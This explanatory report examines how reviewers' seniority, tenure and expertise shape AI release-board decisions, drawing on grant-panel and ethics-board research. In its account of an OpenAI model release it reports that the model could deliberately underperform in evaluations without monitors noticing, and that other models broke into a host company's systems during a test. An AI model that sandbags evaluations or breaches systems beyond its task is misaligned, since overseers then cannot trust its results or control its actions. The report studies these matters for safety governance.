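# How reviewer seniority and length of service affect AI safety release decisions

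## What a release board decides, and what seniority and tenure mean

Before an AI company releases a new model, a small group reads the test results and judges whether the model is safe enough. A release board is any group, inside the company or above it, that recommends, approves or blocks a release. Many members of these boards have worked at the company, or in the field, for years. That experience may help them recognise a danger early, but it may also leave them with a view of the risk that fits older models better than the new one.

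No published study appears to measure which effect is larger inside an AI company. The nearest evidence comes from other bodies that approve or reject proposals: research grant panels, committees that vet experiments on people, patent offices, and NASA's launch reviews. These bodies judge different things from a release board and worry about different mistakes, so their results do not carry over directly.

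### One release from start to finish

Most large developers promise a similar sequence of steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds and twelve whose policies include protective measures at release. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the company has said in advance that it will need stronger protections.

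OpenAI published enough about its September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra for an outsider to follow the steps in the release. The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two thresholds for each dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route to severe harm with "no ready precedent".

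Staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with marks the company chose beforehand. The results go to the reviewers in a Capabilities Report. For a model that crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence the protection works and the risk that remains. The reviewers can then recommend release, delay it by asking for more testing, or refuse it by finding the safeguards inadequate and proposing tighter conditions or further protections. A refused model can usually be reconsidered.

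OpenAI first delayed Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models and a hold on the largest planned training run. The company took these further steps partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

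According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), testers had determined by 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, because it had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and turned them into a working attack. As evidence for the safeguards, the same update reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the protections sufficient, limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and released the model two days later.

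The evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra had also become harder to monitor and that, when testers pushed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. A reviewer had to judge how much weight to give that finding against the favorable ones, because test scores can't settle this.

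Even the scores needed interpretation. In one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model got 63% against a mark of 80%, but 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure because the model may be able to answer questions it refuses. For several tests of Critical ability in biology, the company wrote that setting any mark was difficult. It chose provisional marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A reviewer's background can matter most in choosing such marks, because setting one for a harm that nobody has seen takes much more judgment than comparing a score with an agreed mark. A harm for which past cases give little guidance is called a novel risk.

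The reviewer's power also matters. An adviser makes a recommendation that someone else may ignore, a decider settles the matter, and someone with a veto can stop a release but cannot force one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, only advises. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. One overcautious person with a veto can block the release of a safe model, whereas a complacent one lets a dangerous model through only if everyone else who could stop it also fails to.

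### Seniority, tenure and what comes with them

Seniority is a reviewer's rank or standing in the field or organisation. Tenure is how long the reviewer has served on the body or in the organisation it judges. A famous professor who joined a board last month has high seniority and almost no tenure, while an engineer who has spent ten years at a company without promotion has long tenure and low seniority.

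Expertise is distinct from seniority and tenure, and it is specific to a subject. A long-serving software manager may have none when the question is about a virus. OpenAI's framework allows reviewers to consult outside specialists who OpenAI notes "may not necessarily be AI experts", so one person can be an expert on one part of the problem and a beginner on another. Age is also distinct from tenure, since in a young industry a thirty-year-old can be among the longest-serving staff. An insider is a reviewer whom the organisation under review employs, pays or has trained. Salary, shares or friendships can affect an insider's judgement from the first day, before tenure has had any effect.

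The longest-serving members of a body are usually also older, higher in rank and closer to the organisation, so a study that compares "experienced" with "inexperienced" reviewers may be measuring any of these traits.

The effect of tenure is also hard to separate from the effects of when a reviewer joined and when the decision is made, because tenure equals the current year minus the year of joining. Suppose that in 2026 reviewers with ten years' service approve more models than those with one. The ten-year reviewers all joined in 2016 and learned to review on the weak systems of that time. Their leniency may come from that shared training, in which case the 2025 recruits will never acquire it, however long they stay. A researcher could instead follow the same people from 2016 to 2026, which holds their training fixed. But the models, the rules and the commercial pressure also changed over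 that period, and the researcher cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of ten more years in the job without a comparison group or some further assumption.

Departures can create an apparent tenure effect even when no reviewer changes. For example, ten reviewers might join at the same time, five of whom approve 90% of cases and five 60%, for an average of 75%. If four of the stricter reviewers leave in frustration, the average among those who remain is 85%. Reappointment can have the same effect if managers keep the colleagues they find easy to work with. If a chair gives the hardest cases to the most trusted members, those members may look worse than they are.

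The most informative studies avoid at least some of these problems. Some compare reviewers who judged the same case, or whose cases were assigned by a lottery or a queue. Others follow one reviewer through many decisions and compare the changes with those of colleagues who have served for longer or shorter periods. Simply comparing long-serving reviewers with new ones provides little evidence about the effect of length of service itself.

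### Two kinds of error, and why leniency is not accuracy

Reviewers can make a false approval, letting through something they should have stopped, or a false rejection, stopping something they should have let through. Both errors can do harm. Withholding a safe model denies people its uses, and even a conditional approval can deny them some of those uses. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

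Leniency is how readily a reviewer approves models overall, and accuracy is how well the reviewer tells safe models from dangerous ones. The table shows three invented reviewers who each judge the same 100 models, 20 dangerous and 80 safe. In the last column, a false approval is weighted as seven times as bad as a false rejection.

| Reviewer | Models approved | False approvals (of 20) | False rejections (of 80) | Weighted cost |
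|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 32 | 46 |
| Lenient | 80 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Sharp | 80 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

In the standard statistical model, each reviewer sees a noisy signal of danger and rejects an AI model if the signal is above some cut-off. The strict and lenient reviewers are equally good at telling dangerous AI models from safe ones, but they use different cut-offs. The sharp reviewer approves as many AI models as the lenient one but makes a quarter as many mistakes. The lenient reviewer makes fewer errors than the strict one (16 versus 34) because most AI models in the example are safe. The strict reviewer ranks higher once false approvals count seven times as much as false rejections.

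Approval rates alone therefore cannot show whether long service improves judgement or just moves the cut-off. Economists have the same problem when they study courts. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu argued in 2022 that the usual statistical condition for comparing lenient and strict judges implies that all the judges are equally skilled. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) uses a weaker condition that allows skill to differ too. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) similarly separates doctors' skill at diagnosing urinary infections from how they weigh the drawbacks of treating and not treating. In its model, each doctor gets a noisy signal of whether the patient is ill, and less noise means more skill.

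Raters can disagree almost entirely because they use different cut-offs. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) examined language models, rather than people, as screeners for depression. Among the more accurate raters, pairs disagreed on an average of 40% of patients, and 38 of those percentage points came from some raters flagging far more people than others. The raters with a low bar flagged almost everyone the strict ones did, plus others. Resetting the cut-offs so that each rater flagged about the right share of people halved the disagreement and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that every split vote is a dispute about the evidence.

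Attachment to earlier views can lead to false rejections or false approvals, depending on what is being judged. A grant panel that distrusts unfamiliar ideas marks down a good proposal, while a release board that distrusts warnings about unfamiliar hazards ("we have heard this before and nothing happened") approves a dangerous model. Evidence that veteran grant reviewers are hard on new ideas would therefore be a reason to expect veteran release reviewers to be too easy on new risks, if the habit carries over at all.

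### A veteran and a newcomer

Experience can mislead even someone who reasons correctly, as a small calculation shows. Two reviewers want to estimate the chance that a release causes harm. Before seeing any cases, both treat every rate of harm from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). With that prior, after *n* releases of which *h* did harm, the best estimate of the chance that the next one does harm is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

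The veteran has seen 40 releases and the newcomer eight, all of them safe. Then the company releases five models of a new kind, and two cause harm.

| Cases that the reviewer counts | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier releases only | 1/42 (2.4%) | 1/10 (10%) |
| Earlier releases and the five new ones | 3/47 (6.4%) | 3/15 (20%) |
| The five new ones only | 3/7 (43%) | 3/7 (43%) |

A uniform prior is pessimistic, since it puts the chance of harm at one half before the first release. A more optimistic prior would lower both reviewers' estimates, but the same five cases would still change the veteran's estimate less, because they are a smaller share of the cases the veteran has seen.

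The difference can decide the vote. If a false approval is seven times as bad as a false rejection, a reviewer should approve when the chance of harm is below one in eight, or 12.5%. Both reviewers approve before the bad news. Afterwards, the veteran puts the chance of harm at 6.4% and still approves, while the newcomer puts it at 20% and does not. They apply the same cut-off but disagree about how likely harm is, so an observer who saw only the votes would wrongly call the veteran lenient.

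Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether the risk has changed. If every release, old or new, carries a 5% chance of harm, the two failures in five were bad luck. The veteran's 6.4% is then close, because the long record prevented an overreaction, while the newcomer's 20% is four times too high. If the new kind of model actually causes harm in 30% of cases, both estimates are too low, but the veteran's is much further off. The newcomer's estimate is the closer one whenever the true rate for the new models is above about 13%, the midpoint between the two estimates.

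The veteran is also slow to catch up. If two in every five of the new models kept causing harm, the veteran's estimate would not pass 20% until the eighth batch of five, by the end of which 16 releases would have caused harm.

This assumes that the veteran keeps treating the 40 old releases as precedent, or a guide to the present decision. A veteran who sees that they no longer apply and drops them arrives at 43%, well above the 20% of a newcomer who still counts eight old cases. A veteran who gives each old case a fifth of its former weight also arrives at exactly 20%. If the chance of harm were really 2.4%, two or more failures would occur in only about one of every 185 sets of five releases, so such a result is itself a hint that something has changed.

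A reviewer's record determines whether they overestimate or underestimate risk, and long service just makes the error harder to correct. If ten of the veteran's 40 releases had caused harm, the estimated risk would start at 26%, and five safe releases under much better safeguards would lower it only to 23%, so the veteran would keep rejecting models that had become safe.

For the gravest harms, no board can wait for two failures in five. It has to notice beforehand that the old cases are no longer informative, and for that it needs to know why past releases were safe, not just how many were. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas the framework tracked. It added that strong safeguards might be needed against new kinds of severe harm that had never happened. On that account, past releases were safe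 because the models were weak, so the clean record is little evidence that a strong model is safe. A veteran who knows this can discount the record before anything goes wrong, and may do so sooner than a newcomer who knows only that nothing has gone wrong.

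## Grant panels: how expertise, experience and status change the scores

Grant reviewers judge research that nobody has done yet, so they too must decide how far their knowledge of earlier projects applies to a new one. Several reviewers usually score the same proposal, so researchers can compare the scores of specialists and generalists, or of senior and junior scientists.

Funders seldom learn what a rejected project would have achieved, so most of these studies measure scores or the agreement between them, and few can test accuracy. A wrong approval by a release board could also do much more harm than one by a grant panel, which loses only some money.

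### A randomised test of distance and novelty

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages, for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as evaluators. Roughly a third had published on the disease, another third had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each group was split about evenly between junior and senior faculty.

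Every evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. Random assignment is rare in this field because funders normally send a proposal to the people who know most about its subject.

To measure how far a proposal lay from an evaluator's own field, the researchers hired a librarian to label each proposal with keywords from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers, about 12 per proposal. They then counted how often each keyword appeared on the evaluator's own papers and compared the two lists with a formula called cosine similarity:

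similarity = (**p** · **e**) / (|**p**| |**e**|)

Here **p** has a 1 for each of the proposal's keywords and a 0 for every other keyword, and **e** lists the number of papers the evaluator has on each keyword. Suppose there were only three keywords, diabetes, insulin and imaging, and a proposal had the first two, so that **p** = (1, 1, 0). An evaluator with three papers on diabetes and four on insulin has **e** = (3, 4, 0) and a similarity of 7/(√2 × 5), or 0.99. An evaluator with one paper on insulin and seven on imaging has a similarity of 1/(√2 × √50), or 0.10. The researchers ranked all the real pairs of evaluators and proposals from the closest to the most distant.

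The novelty score depends only on the proposal. It is the share of the proposal's keyword pairs that no earlier article had combined in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical articles. Twelve keywords form 66 pairs, and the researchers looked up every one. The score misses new ideas that use familiar keywords, and it counts pointless new combinations as novel.

| Comparison | Difference in score (points out of 10) | Standard error |
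|---|---|---|
| Evaluators outside the disease field, compared with those inside it | +0.37 | 0.12 |
| Most distant evaluator, compared with the closest, on the same proposal | +1.10 | 0.19 |
| The same, allowing for how lenient each evaluator is in general | +0.86 | 0.33 |
| Most novel proposal, compared with the least novel, with controls | −2.67 | 0.64 |
| The same, without controls | −0.25 | 0.20 |

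Specialists therefore scored more harshly than outsiders. The gap of 0.86 is about half a standard deviation of the scores after removing the averages for each proposal and each evaluator. Because proposals were randomly assigned to evaluators, closeness to the subject very probably caused the gap.

The evidence for the novelty penalty is weaker. Nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else the same, so the researchers adjusted for the author's publications and citations, the topic, the length and several other features. They had this information only for proposals from inside the school, which left 689 scores from only around 50 proposals, or about 14 scores each. Without the adjustments, the penalty is a tenth of the size and almost disappears. Boudreau and colleagues point out that adding more controls hardly changed the estimate, which is somewhat reassuring,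 but the result still depends heavily on the adjustments being right.

Among the more conventional proposals, evaluators' scores rose with novelty. The penalty for novelty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. Doubts about whether the novel projects were feasible could explain less than half of that loss.

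### Why specialists might score lower

Boudreau and colleagues found that average scores varied with an evaluator's distance from the subject, but they detected no difference in scatter. If distance only added noise, evaluators who knew little about a subject would instead give more scattered scores than specialists, with the same average.

Self-interest is another possible explanation. Scientists might promote work like their own to bring attention to their field, or mark it down because it competes for the same money. Either motive should be strongest for the proposals closest to the evaluator's own work, but scores rose evenly with distance across the whole range. Evaluators were also not especially harsh on proposals that were both close to their work and highly novel, which would have been the most obvious threats to their own research.

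The authors prefer an explanation based on bounded rationality, the idea that people judge with limited attention and knowledge. A specialist notices more about a proposal than an outsider does. If a project's promise is plain from its summary but its technical flaws are visible only to someone who knows the methods, most of the extra things a specialist notices will be flaws. The authors suggest that evaluators misread highly novel proposals because they apply habits of thought formed on familiar work.

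This theory fits the pattern, but if specialists had given higher scores, it could have explained that too by supposing that they noticed hidden merits. It therefore needs separate evidence that reviewers' attention goes to flaws. *Peer review*, by Gallo and Schmaling, supplies some. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of imaginary proposals. Each reviewer scored one with no weaknesses and another with weaknesses in the research plan, the lead scientist or both. The risks in a proposal predicted the scores better than its strengths did. The reviewers' own tolerance for risk, estimated from a personality questionnaire, did not predict them. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited completed the survey, and they scored summaries rather than full proposals, so this is supporting evidence at most.

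Boudreau and colleagues also tried to check whether the specialists' lower scores were more accurate. They ranked the proposals by the score of the single closest evaluator and compared that with the ranking by the average of all the evaluators. The typical proposal moved by about 32 places, but some movement was to be expected because one person's score varies more than an average of 14. To remove some of this noise, they adjusted the specialists' scores for personal leniency and for distance. Among the better proposals, the specialists' ranking then moved further from the group's, which they took as a sign that specialists saw subtle differences that the others had missed. That may be right, but they had no later results to compare the scores with, and they accept that very novel projects could be worse on average.

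Averaging reviewers' scores may further penalize novel proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that novel ideas are less likely to win high marks from every reviewer, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to pass over them. The medical school's scores do not fit that account well. Evaluators there gave novel proposals lower marks but disagreed about them no more than about ordinary ones, so a larger panel would not help in that case.

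If specialists do see more flaws, a virologist on a release board should find more flaws in a biological safety case than a software manager would, and should approve it less readily. This is an argument for subject expertise. The experiment provides almost no evidence about rank or length of service. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant difference in how distance affected senior and junior evaluators. However, the estimated difference was −0.49 points with a standard error of 0.74, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between about −1.9 and +1.0, a range wider than the distance effect itself. The paper tests for such differences only in the effect of distance, so whether senior scientists penalise novelty more than junior ones remains open.

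### When reviewers know whose work it is

The medical school hid the applicants' names, but most funders do not. An AI company could not do the same, because its reviewers usually know which team built the model.

A 2015 study by the economist Danielle Li of committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, points the opposite way from the experiment. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) reports that Li treated applicants as close to a committee when its members had cited their work, and found that this closeness raised their chance of funding. The committees were also better informed about these applicants. Their use of these connections raised the correlation between funding decisions and the quality of applications by about 30%, using later citations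 as a proxy for quality.

In the noisy-signal model, members who know an applicant's work receive a clearer signal but also use a more generous cut-off. A rule that excludes them removes both the information and the generosity. Whether the rule helps depends on the size of each effect and on which kind of error does more harm. A funder choosing among respectable projects may reasonably accept a little favouritism in exchange for better information, but a generous cut-off is much worse for a release board worried about rare, severe harm.

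Li's result and the experiment's could differ for several reasons. NIH committees see names and discuss applications together, while the medical school's evaluators worked alone and without names. The studies also measure closeness differently. Citing someone's work partly reflects a social or professional tie, but a reviewer can share a subject with an applicant without having one.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson tried to separate these explanations using 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers saw the applicants' names, rated their own expertise on each application, and did not discuss the applications with each other. Specialists were again harsher, with the most expert reviewers scoring applications 0.84 points worse on a five-point scale than the least expert. So knowing the applicant's name does not by itself make specialists favour the applicant. The reviewer's tie to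 the applicant, or the committee discussion, seems to matter more.

Among 11,624 applications to Canada's national health research agency from 2012 to 2014, those on which a panel member had declared a conflict of interest scored 0.09 points higher on a scale that ran up to 4.9, after adjustment for the applicant's publications and funding record. The conflicted member had left the room for both the discussion and the vote. The difference is small, but less than 0.1 often separated funded applications from unfunded ones. The reason is uncertain. Colleagues who serve together for years may score one another's associates generously, or well-connected applicants may be better in ways that publication counts miss. If collegiality is the cause, asking an insider to step out of a decision will not remove the influence of their working relationships with those who remain.

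Gallo and colleagues classed assistant professors and their equivalents as junior and everyone above them as senior. The two groups were about equally strict on average, but expertise affected their scores differently when the applicant was senior. In those cases, a standard deviation more expertise made a junior reviewer's score about 0.24 points harsher and a senior reviewer's only 0.09 points harsher.

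Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers rely more on an applicant's track record, and so judge a weak method less harshly when the applicant has a good reputation. The Canadian scores loosely fit this idea, since main reviewers gave more credit to applicants with a history of winning grants when both reviewers were highly expert. However, Gallo and colleagues did not measure ties between reviewers and applicants. Measurement error could also explain the result. Reviewers rated their own expertise, and if senior reviewers did so less precisely, the link between expertise and score would look weaker among them even if they judged applications the same way as other reviewers.

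If the reputation account is correct, a senior reviewer deciding on a release may judge a team's eleventh safety case more leniently than its contents deserve because they know the team has shipped ten safe models. This resembles the veteran's mistake of counting old cases that no longer apply, but here the cases come from the team's record rather than the reviewer's own.

### Who changes their mind

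Panel members also influence one another. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues measured how much. They recruited faculty from seven US medical schools to review 47 early-stage research proposals. After each reviewer had scored a proposal, the researchers showed them artificial scores attributed to other anonymous reviewers and let them revise their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the artificial scores were higher or lower than the reviewer's own, and whether they appeared to come from the reviewer's discipline. Only the original scores counted towards the awards.

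Reviewers who saw other scores changed their own 47% of the time. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* reported that nobody did so in a control group that could revise without seeing other scores. The most highly cited reviewers revised 24% less often than the others, and women 13% more often than men. The highly cited reviewers seem to have trusted their own judgement more, since everyone was anonymous and they had no public position to defend.

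Highly cited reviewers who seldom revise their scores may be right not to. Suppose you and another reviewer make independent, unbiased estimates of a proposal's quality, with typical errors of *s*₁ and *s*₂ respectively. The most accurate combination moves your estimate towards the other by the fraction *s*₁²/(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). If you are both equally accurate, you should move halfway. If your typical error is half the other reviewer's, you should move only a fifth of the way. We cannot tell from the experiment whether outstanding scientists who seldom revise are reasoning well or are overconfident, because nobody knows the true quality of the proposals. Citations also measure standing within a field, and are a poor guide to how well someone judges a project outside it.

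A reviewer who refuses to change a score gains influence, whatever the reason for refusing. If three people score a proposal 8, 4 and 4, the average is 5.3. If each then moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the scores become 6, 5 and 5, and the average stays at 5.3. If the first reviewer refuses to move, the scores become 8, 5 and 5, and the average rises to 6, even though each member still formally has one vote. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that adding people with a different perspective to a committee may change its decisions less than expected, because some members yield more than others. This difference is also one reason to have members write down a first judgement before they hear anyone else's.

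The direction of the disagreement also mattered. Reviewers who had given a very high score lowered it 64% of the time after seeing lower ones, while those who had given a very low score raised it only 24% of the time after seeing higher ones. The formula above doesn't justify this difference, because the best adjustment depends on the size of the errors and is the same in both directions. Two field experiments with 369 evaluators from seven universities may help explain it. After seeing scores that matched or exceeded their own, evaluators wrote shorter comments that focused more on their confidence or on consistency with the other reviewers, and they did little new work on the proposal itself. Reviewers seem to re-examine a proposal for problems after seeing lower scores, but not for merits after seeing higher ones.

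In a grant competition this asymmetry hurts risky ideas, since a reviewer who gives a low score tends to keep it while the others lower theirs. A release board might benefit from it. If one member reports a serious danger and the rest look harder, the board will make fewer false approvals. But that assumes reviewers treat approval as the risky choice. Where a company treats delay as the risky choice, because a rival is about to launch or a date has been announced, the warning could fail to change anyone's mind. No grant experiment has included that kind of pressure.

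### Experience narrows disagreement, expertise widens it

The clearest evidence on experience itself comes from the European Union. In *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?*, Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues studied 158,377 evaluations from three Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, which fund fellowships, doctoral training and staff exchanges, and 5,821 from COST, a programme for research networks. For each evaluation, they measured the gap between the reviewer's score and the average of all scores given to that proposal before the panel met.

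In all three Marie Curie schemes, reviewers who had evaluated more proposals for the same scheme in earlier years gave scores closer to the average. Earlier experience with the other schemes made no significant difference. Reviewers evidently learned things specific to one scheme: its criteria, the usual standard of its applicants, and how its other reviewers tend to score.

Reviewing experience had a small effect. In the fellowship scheme, each proposal a reviewer had previously evaluated narrowed the gap by 0.017 points on a 100-point scale. Twenty would narrow it by about a third of a point, compared with an average gap of 7.4 points. In COST the effect was not statistically significant, but reviewers there had evaluated only about one earlier proposal on average, so any effect of experience would have been hard to detect.

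Disagreement also varied with recent practice. Within one round of fellowship reviews, it rose slightly until a reviewer had about eight proposals and then fell. Going from 18 proposals to 28 reduced it by around 15%. A suggested explanation is that extra work leaves less time for each proposal but also gives the reviewer more proposals to compare, and the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of proposals. A release board that meets four times a year gets hardly any of this benefit.

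These reviewers' experience was not randomly assigned. Agencies may invite back the people whose scores cause the least trouble, so long-serving reviewers could be closer to the consensus even if nobody had learned anything. The statistical model allows for stable differences between reviewers, but it relies partly on comparisons between different people, so it cannot fully rule out this explanation.

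Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues tested a wider set of explanations in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). They collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and fixed their questions and methods before analysing the reviews. They expected panels with more young reviewers to disagree more. The main analysis found no such relationship, but a simpler check on a larger sample found a small one. They used age as a stand-in for experience because the funders' records did not show how much reviewing anyone had done before the data began. The result therefore does not contradict the European finding, which was based on a direct count of proposals.

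Outside experts, whom the funders had chosen for their subject knowledge, disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, the opposite of what the Norwegian team had predicted. Gallo and colleagues had found a slight difference in the same direction among their American reviewers. Specialists may know of more reasons to doubt a method, and they may belong to rival schools of thought. The funders did not assign reviews at random, so they may also have sent specialists the most difficult applications.

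Experience on a review body and knowledge of its subject have opposite effects on how much a reviewer agrees with the other members. Someone who has sat on a release board for years will probably have learned what its members regard as acceptable, while a new member with deep knowledge of a hazard is more likely to disagree with them. A board that judged its members by how smoothly they agreed would always prefer the long-serving member, for reasons unrelated to danger.

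### Why agreement is not accuracy

Seeber and colleagues treat the average score as an approximation of the correct one. This is often reasonable for routine proposals, since independent errors partly cancel out, but it fails when reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose three people rate the danger of a model from 1 to 10, and the true answer is 8. If they say 2, 2 and 8, the average is 4. The two who are badly wrong are 2 points from the average and the one who is exactly right is 4 points from it, so the only accurate reviewer is rated the least reliable. If that person spends the next few years learning to score as colleagues do, the reviewers will disagree less, but the board's ratings will become less accurate.

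Very low agreement is still a problem, because an application's score then depends more on who happens to read it than on the research. Seeber and colleagues summarise a 2018 study in which Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 NIH applications. The reviewers did not agree on the scores, the written strengths and weaknesses, or how many points to deduct for a given set of weaknesses.

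The Norwegian data allow a more exact version of this point. The reliability of a single score is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, as opposed to differences between reviewers and chance. At the four funders it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging helps, according to a standard formula:

reliability of an average of *k* scores = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

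where *r* is the reliability of one score. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good", the best funder would need eight reviewers per application and the worst would need 14. They actually used between three and five. A release board of five people whose individual judgements were as unreliable as these would reach somewhere between 0.52 and 0.67, and adding members would improve matters only slowly. The formula also assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who trained together and have worked in the same building ever since.

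Scores can be unreliable even when reviewers disagree little. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest gaps between reviewers and also the least reliable single scores. Its reviewers gave nearly every application similar marks, which kept the gaps small but did little to separate good applications from bad ones. Similarly, a release board that approved every model unanimously would show no disagreement, but its votes would not separate safe models from unsafe ones.

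Reviewers' different cut-offs explain little of the disagreement here, unlike in the depression study described earlier. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted for each Norwegian reviewer's general strictness or leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of it came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. At the medical school, however, the identity of the evaluator accounted for 19% of the variation in scores, so personal strictness can matter a good deal where reviewers work alone. A board that wants to know whether its members differ in general strictness or in how they read particular cases needs to keep their individual judgements, because it can't tell from a single agreed verdict.

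Testing the accuracy of panel scores requires data on outcomes, and the evidence is mixed. Panels seem better at recognising exceptional proposals than at ranking good ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) reviews an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that nearly all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where funders usually set the cutoff, the grant with the better score was the more successful of two about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this weakness is inevitable because high-scoring proposals resemble one another more than a random sample would. Unfunded projects also have no results to count.

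Experienced reviewers also make simple mistakes. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 public health professors score short proposal descriptions, some of them after watching a brief training video. The video raised agreement between reviewers, and it raised accuracy among both novices and experienced reviewers. Accuracy here meant matching a description to the right point on the NIH's scale, not predicting whether a project would succeed. A later review of ten controlled trials, cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, found no clear evidence that any method of training reviewers works. Still, the experienced reviewers in this study had been misusing a scale they had every opportunity to learn, and a few minutes of instruction helped.

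### Age and resistance to new ideas

Much of this research builds on the work of the historian Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a field's established framework shapes which questions its members find interesting and which answers they will accept, so work outside the framework meets resistance. Boudreau and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test that idea, and the penalty on the most novel proposals supports it, subject to the reservations about controls described above.

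The physicist Max Planck made a stronger claim, now known as Planck's principle, that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up that is used to it. Kuhn's argument applies to anyone trained in the framework, including a new assistant professor, while Planck's requires older scientists to resist more than younger ones. The grant studies offer little support for that. At the medical school, the number of years since an evaluator's graduation did not change how distance affected the scores. In the European fellowship scheme, older reviewers' scores were slightly further from the average, by about a third of a point for every 30 years of age. If older scientists were defending a consensus, one would expect their scores to be closer to the average.

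None of these comparisons fairly tests Planck's principle, because none measures whether older reviewers reject the particular ideas that later proved right. They also cannot separate age from generation, a limit that Hesselberg and colleagues acknowledge in their null result. If Planck is right, a release board with an empty seat would benefit from a younger reviewer, but if Kuhn is right, a younger reviewer from the same laboratory may have learned the same blind spots, and the board would do better to choose someone with different training.

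## Research ethics boards: precedent, membership and missing evidence

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The British equivalent is a research ethics committee. Both resemble a release board more closely than a grant panel does, because their main job is to prevent harm and they can refuse permission. Researchers have sat in on IRB meetings and sent boards test cases, but nobody appears to have measured whether longer-serving members make better or worse decisions.

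### How an IRB works

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on human research, sets the minimum membership of an ethics board. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members with varying backgrounds. The US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the members to include a scientist, a non-scientist, and a person with no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. The same person can be both the non-scientist and the member with no tie. A member with a conflict of interest may answer the board's questions about a project but may not otherwise take part in reviewing it. The board can invite outside specialists, but they cannot vote.

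A researcher submits a protocol, the written plan of the study. If the study poses no more than minimal risk and is of a type on a published list, the chair or an experienced member chosen by the chair can approve it alone, but only the full board can refuse it. Other protocols go to a meeting, usually after one member has studied the documents in detail. More than half of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. A five-person board can therefore meet with three members and approve a protocol with two votes.

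The IRB can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It normally reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and it can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, so it cannot issue a binding refusal.

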